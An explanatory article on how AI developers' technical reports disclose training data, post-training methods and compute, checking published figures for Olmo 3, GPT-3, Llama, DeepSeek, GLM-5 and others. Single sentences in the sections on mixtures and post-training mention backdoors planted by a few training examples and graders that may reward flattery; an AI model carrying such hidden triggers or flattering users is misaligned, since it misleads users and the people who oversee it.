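# Technical Reports on AI Training Data and Infrastructure as a Form of Transparency

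## What a technical report is and what it could disclose

In artificial intelligence (AI), a technical report is a developer's description of how it built a model and how well the model performs. Developers usually publish the report without peer review when they release the model. Some reports list every source of text the model learned from and the share of each, while others describe the training data in a single sentence. The report is often outsiders' main source of information about what went into a model, and sometimes their only one.

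What a report could disclose depends on what happens in training. A language model is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, and the training software adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions. The resulting model can continue a text but is a poor assistant, and post-training makes it a useful one. Developers typically train it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights based on the score for each attempt.

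*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the relative sizes of the training stages for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Ai2 then trained the models on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, and on up to 100 billion more to prepare them for long documents. Training the larger model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, the processor chips that do the arithmetic, and post-training took only nine of those days.

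### From web page to training data

Most pretraining text comes from the web, so many of a developer's decisions about data concern which pages to keep. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, might copy a hobbyist's page explaining the tides. Some developers run their own crawlers, and many also use Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots. Ai2 started from 104 of those snapshots, holding 252.6 billion documents, and published enough detail for a reader to follow a page like the one about tides through every later step.

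Extraction software first removes the page's code and leaves the text. Filters then discard spam and adult sites, pages that are too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and any page that a classifier does not recognize as English. These steps cut Ai2's collection to 38.8 billion documents. They would discard a Portuguese page about tides, though another developer might use it. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual corpus, started with the text that an English filter had discarded, about 60 percent of the extracted text.

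Ai2 then removed duplicates, which arise because crawlers save the same page repeatedly and other sites copy it. It deleted exact copies, which made up 67 percent of the pool, then near-copies, and finally repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, keeping at least one instance of each. That left 9.7 billion documents, under 4 percent of the original number.

The last step determines how much each surviving page counts. Ai2 sorted its web pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 bands of quality. It chose the balance of topics by training many very small models on different mixtures, fitting a formula that related mixture to test performance, and using the formula to find the mixture with the best predicted performance. This greatly increased the share of science and software. Within each topic, quality then determined how often a page was repeated. In an example that Ettinger and colleagues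 plot, the worst 40 percent of pages are dropped and the best 5 percent appear seven times. General web pages made up about 76 percent of the final data mixture, academic PDFs 13.6 percent, computer code 6.9 percent, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04 percent.

Developers do not agree on these steps. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes removing near-duplicates only within each snapshot, because pages that recur across snapshots turned out to be more likely to contain relevant facts. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) instead describes removing duplicates across whole datasets, several of which derive from Common Crawl, which eliminated 11.6 percent of the tokens. Both teams could truthfully write "we deduplicated our web data", but a reader could not tell from that sentence which method they had used.

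How much a reader learns depends on what kind of disclosure is made, as well as whether anything is disclosed. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates documentation from access. Documentation describes the data (its size, sources and processing, and whether it includes personal or copyrighted material) and the supply chain behind it, such as licenses, vendors and the people who labeled examples. Access lets outsiders check whether a given document is in the data, look at samples, or obtain the full dataset. A technical report on its own mostly provides documentation. It can also document infrastructure by stating the type and number of chips, how long they ran, and the training compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations.

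### Reports, cards, datasheets and summaries

The natural readers of a technical report are engineers and researchers, who may want to build on the method. People often confuse technical reports with several other documents that cover related topics.

A system card, or model card, describes a model's uses, limits and safety tests. The form goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which proposed a standard document to let developers, policymakers and prospective users compare models. Training data was one of its nine headings, according to *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), which also reports a concern that the cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs. The cards have since become much longer, mostly because developers have added tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1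 is about 210 pages long, and its section on training data and process takes up less than one page. Customers, regulators and outside reviewers read these cards. For example, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's cards with one another and with those of OpenAI and Google to assess how verifiable they are.

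A datasheet describes a dataset rather than a model. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics. The paper proposed a similar document recording why a dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what uses it suits. It is mainly for people considering training a model on the dataset.

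The public summary is the only one of the four documents required by law. European Union law requires providers of general-purpose models to fill in an official template on training content. The resulting summary is of most interest to copyright holders and others outside the field. The template allows broad answers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the amount of text as "more than 10 trillion tokens" and names only one public dataset, Common Crawl.

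### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Outsiders may get access to a model as well as documents about it. With a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, they can send requests and study the answers, but cannot download the weights. They can run, examine and modify an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi, on their own machines, but the weights do not come with a list of the training data, which the developer may keep secret. A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code, and its data or the means to rebuild that data. Ai2's OLMo, Apertus and Marin are the usual examples. Anyone with enough computers can search their corpora, count the contents and repeat the training.

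Repeating the training still does not prove that the developer followed the published recipe. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trace the problem to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ in its last digits from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and different chips add long sums in different orders. Someone who retrains an open model will therefore get slightly different weights, and cannot be sure whether rounding or undisclosed data caused the difference. For their own small model of 1.6 billion parameters, Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every operation and published a checkpoint every 100 steps. An auditor can replay any step on one ordinary machine and match it bit for bit, and many auditors together could check the whole run. The researchers call such a model "fully auditable", a standard that the well-known open models do not meet.

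### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI itself once published a good deal. Its paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has a table of training data with these figures:

| Source | Weight in the mixture | Passes through the data | Size in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, after filtering | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
| WebText2, pages collected by following links | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
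| Books2 | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |
| Books1 | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
| English-language Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |

In the text around it, OpenAI explains that it filtered 45 terabytes of Common Crawl down to 570 gigabytes and trained the model on Nvidia V100 chips in a cluster provided by Microsoft. OpenAI also admits that it tried to remove test questions from the training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much.

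Readers can check figures this specific with simple arithmetic. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so a 22 percent weight comes to 66 billion, or about 3.5 passes through WebText2. The table lists 2.9, and rounding does not account for the gap. The discrepancy is small and may have an innocent explanation. Readers cannot check the entries for Books1 and Books2. The paper describes these datasets only as "internet-based books corpora", and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that OpenAI had never released them, so outsiders could not examine 16 percent of the training mixture.

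The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published three years later in March 2023, included no such table. OpenAI described the pretraining data as publicly available data, such as internet data, and data licensed from third parties. Citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI said it planned to give further technical details to additional third parties, who could advise on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness. The chart showing how accurately OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from smaller models gives compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers cannot work out the actual amount from it.

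OpenAI did disclose some facts about training data that affected GPT-4's test scores. Parts of one benchmark, BIG-bench, had accidentally entered the training set, and OpenAI had deliberately included part of the training set of another, GSM-8K. Even so, Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) used GPT-4 as its example of an industry growing less transparent.

### From disclosure to accountability

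The usual argument for disclosure is that it makes developers accountable. This takes four steps: the developer discloses a fact, an outsider can check it, the outsider finds a fault, and someone can make the developer respond. Checking claims and finding faults is external scrutiny. Accountability also requires the response. *Accountability of Generative AI* (2025), following earlier work, defines it as a relationship in which one party must answer to another.

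Releasing a corpus lets outsiders check it, but does not by itself ensure that the problems they find are fixed. *SwaFlow* (2026) trained its own models on the corpus that Ai2 had released for Olmo 3. It recounted the tokens and found that the web portion marks certain passages for removal as duplicates but includes no instructions for removing them. These passages appear in 14.3 percent of documents but make up only 1.63 percent of the text. *SwaFlow* left them in, and nothing obliges Ai2 to address the gap.

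Disclosure can fail because a developer discloses nothing, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's hardware, or because it discloses the wrong kind of information. A novelist who wants to know whether a model was trained on her book can't find out from a statement that the data includes copyrighted works. She needs to query the data itself, but the disclosure laws that Shen and colleagues examine require only descriptions. They call this mismatch between a rule's aim and the information it requires the "specification gap".

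Checking a developer's list of training data can fail because a finished model is poor evidence of what it was trained on. The model may have memorized a passage that it never reproduces. It may also produce a passage word for word that was not in its data, by piecing together fragments of others. It is hard to show that a developer used a dataset it listed, and harder to show that the list is complete, since the checker has to guess what might be missing.

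Even where disclosures can be checked, nobody may be checking them. Shen and colleagues compare them with American food labels, which advocates of "nutrition facts for AI" treat as a model. When the Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994, 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content, and the agencies responsible later stopped random sampling. Few government bodies have the staff to do better with training data. Ordinary users could not absorb full disclosures, so the work would fall to journalists, academics and nonprofits.

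A fault can also come to light without consequences. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores developers on what they reveal, treats transparency as a prerequisite for accountability but warns that organizations often keep bad practices unless the public or a government presses them. Under its scoring, a company that discloses that it pays its data workers less than a living wage still earns the point. Customers who object may have no alternative if every competitor trains on much the same web data. Developers can also have a reason to withhold their sources, because an honest list gives copyright holders material for a lawsuit. Shen and colleagues observe that a developer may rationally choose to break a disclosure rule if the penalty for disclosing too little is smaller than the damages such a lawsuit could bring.

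## What the reports say about training data

Developers that release a model's weights usually state how many tokens they trained it on. They tend to give less detail about where the text came from, and some now give less than they once did. In its 2023 report on the first Llama models, Meta listed every source of training data and the proportion of the data sampled from each, as OpenAI had done for GPT-3. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, compared that report with the ones for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 and found no such list in the later two. For Llama 3.1, Meta gave proportions only for broad categories of text.

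Islam and Zaman checked Meta's Llama reports against yes-or-no criteria, three on how the developer processed its data and seven on how it acquired the data. The Llama 1 report met all three processing criteria, the Llama 2 report met none, and the Llama 3.1 report met all three. The number of acquisition criteria met fell from two to one to zero. The one that the Llama 2 report still met concerned usage data, meaning records of how people use a developer's products. The Llama 3.1 report also no longer met a criterion on the languages in the corpus. A report can fail a criterion and still contain part of the answer, so a count of zero does not mean that Meta disclosed nothing.

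These kinds of detail serve different readers. An engineer assembling a corpus can learn from the Llama 3.1 report how Meta cleaned its text. A newspaper that wants to know whether Meta used its archive would learn more from the Llama 1 report, which names its sources, although those names only narrow the search. As Islam and Zaman point out, a developer that names Common Crawl has not disclosed which pages it kept or how it altered them.

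### Two recent open-weight reports

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives exact engineering details but describes the training data only briefly. For each of two models, it lists the number of layers, the batch size, the peak and final learning rates, and the limits placed on certain values to keep training stable. It explains how DeepSeek built the pretraining data in two paragraphs. The corpus has more than 32 trillion tokens and contains "mathematical contents, codes, web pages, long documents, and other high-quality categories". The two paragraphs do not give any category's share of the corpus, name any website, publisher or dataset, or mention licenses.

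DeepSeek describes some of its choices. It filtered out web pages that software had generated in bulk or from templates, to reduce the risk of model collapse, a decline in quality that can occur when models train on machine-generated text. It gathered more multilingual text than before and favored scientific papers and technical reports among long documents. In mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, it added agentic data, which typically records a model carrying out a task in steps, such as editing and running code.

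For the rest, readers have to consult an older report, because DeepSeek built the corpus on DeepSeek-V3's and "largely" kept V3's pre-processing. Readers of the earlier description cannot tell which steps have changed. Islam and Zaman counted earlier documentation only where a developer had explicitly stated that it still applied.

Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University explain more of their selection in *GLM-5* (2026). They added two classifiers for web pages to the pipeline they had used for GLM-4.5. One uses sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, to find good pages that the standard classifiers missed. The other picks out useful facts from pages of medium or low quality, and they developed it with Wikipedia entries and examples labeled by a language model. For code, they took new snapshots of hosting sites, corrected metadata for files from the public archive Software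 Heritage, and trained classifiers for less common programming languages such as Scala, Swift and Lua. For mathematics and science, they drew on web pages, books and papers, had language models score the documents, and kept only the most educational.

These details explain how the developers judged documents, but not which documents they used. The section on pretraining data names no books or publishers, and it does not give the shares of web pages, code and mathematics or the terms on which the developers obtained the books. Some of its numbers also lack a baseline. The amount of unique code left after removing near-duplicates rose by 28 percent, but the section gives neither the old amount nor the new one.

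Other figures in *GLM-5* are complete enough to check. *GLM-5* describes a pretraining corpus of 27 trillion tokens, followed by mid-training stages of 1 trillion, 500 billion and 50 billion. These add up to 28.55 trillion, which agrees with the stated total of 28.5 trillion. The mid-training data includes about 10 million pairs of issues (bug reports or feature requests) and pull requests (proposed code changes) from code-hosting sites. After filtering, these data came to about 160 billion tokens, or 16,000 per pair (more if the last filters removed some pairs). That is far longer than a typical bug report, and it fits the developers' statement that they joined each pair to the relevant source files.

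*GLM-5* discloses that the last mid-training stage included some data modeled on MRCR, an OpenAI benchmark that tests whether a model can recall details from a very long conversation. The developers also use MRCR to compare model designs. Because the report discloses the training data, readers can attribute a high MRCR score from GLM-5 partly to training on similar data.

### Borrowed datasets and their licenses

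Some developers can be specific about their sources because they use datasets that others have published. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) names the datasets in its 7.1-trillion-token corpus, including Nemotron-CC-v2 for web pages, three mathematics collections (two of them MegaMath and FineMath), and RefineCode for code. Anyone can look up how their makers built them.

Other developers rely even more heavily on the Nemotron datasets, which the chip company NVIDIA made. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, of which about 70 percent came from Nemotron and most of the rest was collected and processed by the developer itself. A flaw in NVIDIA's filtering could therefore affect several models, and researchers could look for it in the published data. But *Motif 3* refers to the Nemotron data its developers "retained", which suggests they left some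 out, so a search of the original datasets would show only what the model might have seen.

Developers' statements about licenses often cover only part of a corpus. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of 10.6 trillion tokens that includes "permissively licensed" source code, meaning code that its owners let others reuse with few conditions. The phrase applies to raw files from public repositories. The same portion of the corpus also contains web pages with code from Common Crawl, but the report gives no license for those. The report also says the developers removed duplicates "at the file level", which would catch two identical files but not one function that programmers had pasted into many different files.

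Licenses on models can also restrict data. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a replacement for MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max, a collection of mathematical web pages that Meta's Llama 3.1 had selected and rewritten. The team wanted to use the original, but models trained on Llama's outputs may be subject to restrictions, and the team thought these might conflict with its plan for an open release. So it repeated the procedure with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI had released. The new collection has more documents than the original but fewer tokens in total. The team also started from every Common Crawl snapshot available through 2025, which could account for the larger number of documents. Because the report names both models, readers can also consider whether the change of model made the documents shorter.

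### Working through a published mixture

When a developer publishes both a total and a set of shares, readers can work out the amount of each kind of text. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 6.9 percent were code, so the model saw about 407 billion tokens of code. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the South Korean company Upstage, gives the amounts directly. Dividing each by their sum gives the shares:

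| Category | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English, general | 13.0 trillion | 65.7% |
| Mathematics and code | 3.7 trillion | 18.7% |
| Korean, general | 1.1 trillion | 5.6% |
| Japanese | 0.8 trillion | 4.0% |
| Other languages | 0.8 trillion | 4.0% |
| Finance, medicine and law | 0.4 trillion | 2.0% |

The amounts add up to 19.8 trillion tokens, and rounding can explain the difference from Upstage's total of 19.7 trillion. The table shows that a model built for Korean users was trained on almost twelve times as much general English as general Korean. Upstage combined code with mathematics, so the table shows only that the model was trained on less than 3.7 trillion tokens of code.

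Upstage also generated 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic data, which would make up 23 percent of the corpus if all of it was used once. The synthetic share reached 64 percent in the later phases of training. At that share, 4.5 trillion tokens would be enough for about 7 trillion tokens of training, so at most about the last third of training could have been that heavily synthetic.

Outsiders need other information to answer many of their questions. A mixture like this one does not identify the books or websites in the English text, so someone who has posted questions on a forum cannot tell whether those posts were included. Upstage names one of the models that wrote the synthetic text, its own Solar Pro 2, and describes the others as permissive open-source models, but the totals do not show how much each model wrote. The totals also do not reveal small amounts of harmful data. Donaghy and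 colleagues note that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers.

Finer categories help with some of these questions. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes another Korean model, built as part of a government project, and gives shares for up to ten categories at each of three points in training, rounded here to one decimal place:

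| Kind of text | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 53.4% | 39.8% | 33.3% |
| Computer code | 17.1% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Encyclopedias | 14.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Questions and answers | 13.0% | 9.0% | 5.4% |
| Books | 0.8% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| Academic writing | 0.7% | 7.2% | 3.9% |
| Mathematics | – | 5.4% | 9.2% |
| Science and engineering | – | 2.5% | 9.1% |
| Reasoning | – | 0.8% | 8.3% |
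| Others | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

This table has a separate row for code and shows how the developers moved from general web text toward technical material. Even a small share can be a lot of text. Before rounding, books made up 0.77 percent of the first stage, or 7.7 billion of every trillion tokens. At about 1.3 tokens per English word, that would be nearly 60,000 novels of 100,000 words each. The table does not list the books or show whether people or models wrote the questions and answers.

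Categories are also hard to compare between reports because each developer defines its own. Mellum2's developers count web pages containing code as code data, while others might count them as web text. Categories can change even within one family of models. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) no longer lists encyclopedias in their own row but includes them under "Etc." with news and articles. Readers therefore cannot follow the encyclopedia share, previously almost 15 percent of one stage, from one model to the next.

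The A.X K2 report warns that its percentages describe the data the developers planned to use, a caution that applies to any published mixture. They had scheduled about 8 trillion tokens for the first stage but stopped after 6.4 trillion. A category that made up 10 percent of the plan would have had 800 billion tokens. The model would have trained on 640 billion of them if they were spread evenly through the schedule, but on none if they were all saved for the last tenth.

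Some developers vary the mixture during training. For Motif 3, software adjusted the balance of categories at every training step, so one set of percentages could only be an average. Donaghy and colleagues avoid this problem by publishing the order of the data as well as its contents. In training their small model, they used random-number generators with fixed starting values to choose the source of each document and to order the files and documents within each source. Anyone who starts the generators from the same values gets the same sequence, whatever machines they use, so outsiders can find out which data the model was trained on at any step.

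### Text written by models

Synthetic data makes token counts harder to interpret, because several versions of the same passage can each add to the total. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025), Moonshot rephrased some existing text so that the model would learn more from it. It rewrote factual documents one chunk at a time and turned mathematical texts into something like a student's study notes. Rewriting an article several times adds tokens to a corpus but no new facts, so the total does not show how much distinct information the corpus contains.

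Developers may also exclude machine-written text from one part of a corpus and add it to another. Zhipu and Tsinghua used filters to "strictly avoid" synthetic and AI-generated text in GLM-5's mathematics and science data. In mid-training, they added synthetic long documents and synthetic records of agents at work, and made the agent records more frequent in the later stages. These choices are compatible, since a developer can control the quality of text it generates but knows little about a machine-written page from the web. A reader who saw only the sentence about filtering could wrongly conclude that the developers had trained GLM-5 entirely on human writing.

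The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) attributes part of the flagship model's 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over Kimi K2 to "refined training and data recipes". Moonshot released the weights and much of the supporting software. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that it released the method of collecting the training data but not the datasets, so outsiders cannot reproduce the model from scratch.

Closed developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI usually disclose less than this. The following table compares developers' disclosures about pretraining and mid-training data, from the most open to the least. The last column lists what the statements in the other two columns leave out.

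| Model | Stated exactly | Stated vaguely | Absent or left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Sources, shares and token counts, with the data itself | How to treat passages marked as duplicates | Whether the training run followed the recipe exactly |
| *Motif 3* | About 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% from Nemotron | Web, technical and synthetic data processed "in-house" | Which sites the in-house web pages came from |
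| *A.X K1 Technical Report* | Shares of up to ten categories in three stages | "Q&A", "Others" | Which books; who wrote the questions and answers |
| *Solar Open Technical Report* | Tokens in six categories; 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens | "Other permissive open-source models" | How much code; which websites |
| Llama 3.1, as described by Islam and Zaman | Shares of broad categories | Origins of the text | Shares of named sources |
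| *GLM-5* | 28.5 trillion tokens; size of each mid-training stage | "Major code hosting platforms", books, papers | Shares of web, code and mathematics; licenses |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | 32 trillion tokens for one model, 33 trillion for the other | "Other high-quality categories" | All shares, named sources and licenses |
| GPT-6 Astra, from its public summary | One named public dataset, Common Crawl | "More than 10 trillion tokens" | The actual number of tokens |

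### Post-training data

A complete account of pretraining data would still leave out much of what shapes a current model. Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more computing used for post-training. On the company's own test of long coding tasks, the score rose from 55.95 to 61.2 percent. Both models come from the same pretraining, so the improvement must come from what Moonshot did afterward. The post describes the additional training as reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains".

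Post-training data is also harder to describe than a pretraining corpus. Pretraining text exists before training starts, so a developer can count it and list its sources. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies tasks, a setting in which the model can attempt them, and a grader that scores each attempt. The model then learns from text it writes during training. To disclose everything, a developer would have to publish the tasks, settings and graders, and possibly billions of words of attempts.

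The method in *GLM-5* shows why each of these matters. For each problem in the reasoning stage, the model makes 32 attempts, and a grader gives each one a reward *R* of 1 if it succeeds or 0 if it fails. The software then calculates how much better or worse each attempt was than the rest of the group:

advantage = (*R* − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes the model more likely to repeat attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat those with a negative one. If 8 of the 32 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is about 5.6. If all 32 succeed or all fail, every reward equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to training.

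Developers therefore look for problems that are hard for their model but possible to solve. Zhipu and Tsinghua kept mathematics and science problems that their previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models could. They call the stronger models "teacher models" and give OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro as examples. The passage describes only checking whether these models can solve the problems. It does not describe distillation, in which a developer trains on a competitor's answers.

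*GLM-5* is fairly informative about where these problems came from. Many of the programming tasks came from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, and from the public datasets TACO and SYNTHETIC-2-RL. Readers can therefore interpret GLM-5's results on contest problems knowing that it was trained on similar ones. Other tasks came from the developers' internal collections and from unnamed annotation vendors, which are companies that supply human-made questions and labels. The developers kept mathematics, science, code and tool use roughly balanced. For later training on longer tasks, they built more than 10,000 software-engineering environments, in which a model works on a real code problem and a program can check the result.

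GLM-5's developers give less detail about the example answers the model learned from before reinforcement learning. Their section on this data lists three categories, but not their sizes or shares: general chat, reasoning, and coding and agent work. The developers write that people and software filtered the role-playing data, but they do not explain whose conversations, if anyone's, it came from. In a later stage, they used answers written by human experts to keep the model from sounding formulaic. They do not say who the experts were or how many answers the experts wrote.

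The grader decides which attempts count as good, so even a full list of tasks would not show what a model learned. A grader can check a mathematics answer against a known solution, but the developer has to define what makes an essay or a piece of advice good. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek wrote rubrics, or lists of grading criteria, and had the model itself judge attempts against them. It reports needing only a small set of human annotations. Readers would have to see the rubrics to know whether this training favored caution, flattery or a political view. Donaghy and colleagues warn that outsiders may not detect some preferences a developer trains into an open-weight model until someone analyzes the particular subject they concern.

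Another common method is on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained (the student) learns from a second model (the teacher). The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. In GLM-5's version, the score for a token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher would have given it 0.4, the score is about 0.7, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.05, the score is about −1.4. The teachers for GLM-5 were versions of the same model saved at the end of earlier training stages. DeepSeek adopted on-policy distillation for V4 in place of a stage that had mixed several kinds of reinforcement learning. A developer can't list the teacher's influence as a set of documents, so a reader would need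 to know how the developer trained the teacher.

Developers have been more willing to release the software for reinforcement learning than the tasks. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot ran Kimi K3's agent training in 51 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where the model could act without affecting real systems. Moonshot published the program that ran these sandboxes, which lets other developers build similar training but does not reveal what the model practiced. One of the more specific statements about Kimi K3.1 Pro's training is that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

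Some developers do disclose their post-training. Ai2 has released post-training data for its OLMo models, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models whose developers took a fully open approach from pretraining through post-training to deployment. The largest, with 375 billion parameters, ranked first or second on most tests of coding and agent work when compared with four open-weight models from around the same time, including GLM-5.2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. A developer can therefore be fully open about post-training and still produce a model that competes with open-weight ones. Checking that the developer followed the published recipe is harder. The step-by-step audit that Donaghy and colleagues designed covers only pretraining.

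## What the reports say about compute and infrastructure

A developer can describe its computers in detail without naming any document in its training data. It can disclose which chips it used, how long the training run lasted and how much compute it took, as well as how often the chips failed, how much electricity they drew and what the run cost. Developers usually give training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and chip time in GPU-hours. For example, 1,000 GPUs running for a day use 24,000 GPU-hours.

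Two sets of documents from 2024 show how much developers can disclose about compute and infrastructure. Meta published *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and a model card for its Llama 3.1 models in July, and DeepSeek published the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* in December.

| | Largest Llama 3.1 model | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia H800 |
| Chips running at once | Up to 16,384 | 2,048 |
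| Parameters used for each token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Chip time | 30.84 million GPU-hours | 2.788 million GPU-hours |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Not stated |
| Cost | Not stated | $5.576 million |
| Carbon emissions | 8,930 tonnes | Not stated |

### Meta's log of interruptions

The chips in a large training run operate in sync, so one failure can stop all of them. Meta logged 466 interruptions over 54 days of training its largest model. It had planned 47 of them, for firmware upgrades and similar maintenance. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148, faults in the GPUs' memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. Meta's software restarted most jobs automatically, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. The cluster still spent more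 than 90 percent of its time on useful training.

Meta also reported that training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because the midday heat slowed the chips. When thousands of chips paused at once, for instance to wait for a slower one, the data center's power draw could change by tens of megawatts, which strained the electricity grid.

The log is detailed enough for a reader to find a mistake in it. Meta attributes 30.1 percent of unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3 percent. Correcting this raises the share attributed to all GPU-related problems from the stated 58.7 percent to about 64 percent.

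Engineers can use these rates to estimate how often a planned cluster will stop. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster the size of DeepSeek's would stop about once a day. DeepSeek reported that it had no unrecoverable loss spikes (sudden worsening of the model's predictions) and never had to return to an earlier checkpoint during its run, but it did not publish a count of hardware failures.

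### Checking a report with arithmetic

Readers can estimate training compute from two numbers that developers of open-weight models often give:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (weights) the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of training tokens. The approximation comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). To make a prediction, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per weight. Calculating how to adjust the weights then takes about four more per weight.

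Training compute can be estimated by multiplying a model's parameters by its training tokens, then by six. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and OpenAI's paper gives 3.14 × 10²³. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, it gives 3.79 × 10²⁵, which matches Meta's figure. The developers probably used much the same formula, so the agreement shows only that their numbers are consistent.

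DeepSeek-V3 allows a better test, because DeepSeek published the chip time separately. The model has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only part of the network, so *N* is 37 billion:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, or about 9.6 billion GPU-seconds. Each chip therefore averaged about 340 trillion operations per second. An H800 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the chips ran at about 35 percent of that peak. This rate is believable for a large run, since Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1.

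The comparison is a weaker check than it seems, because DeepSeek did most of its heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 can process twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. The chips ran at only about 17 percent of their peak 8-bit speed. Even at that peak, the run would have needed about 460,000 GPU-hours, so a reader could reject any lower figure. But DeepSeek's figure is almost six times this minimum, and a reader could not have ruled out a false figure of 1.5 million this way.

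The formula also omits most of the computation for attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones) and the extra module that DeepSeek trained to predict one token further ahead. These omissions make the estimate of compute, and therefore of chip speed, a little too low.

This kind of arithmetic can expose inconsistent numbers, but it can't show that DeepSeek used the chips it named or stopped at 14.8 trillion tokens. Outsiders would need to replay at least part of the training run to check those claims.

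### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

The cost of DeepSeek-V3 became the best-known number in the report. DeepSeek calculated it from the chip time:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Preparing the model for long documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total is not what DeepSeek paid for its chips. The total also covers only the final training run, and DeepSeek stated that it had excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Salaries and the cost of acquiring data are not included either.

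Some of the excluded research took place at other organizations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. Among those that took significant resources, the requirements doubled every year. The price of a final run therefore understates the cost of reaching the same result without others' published methods.

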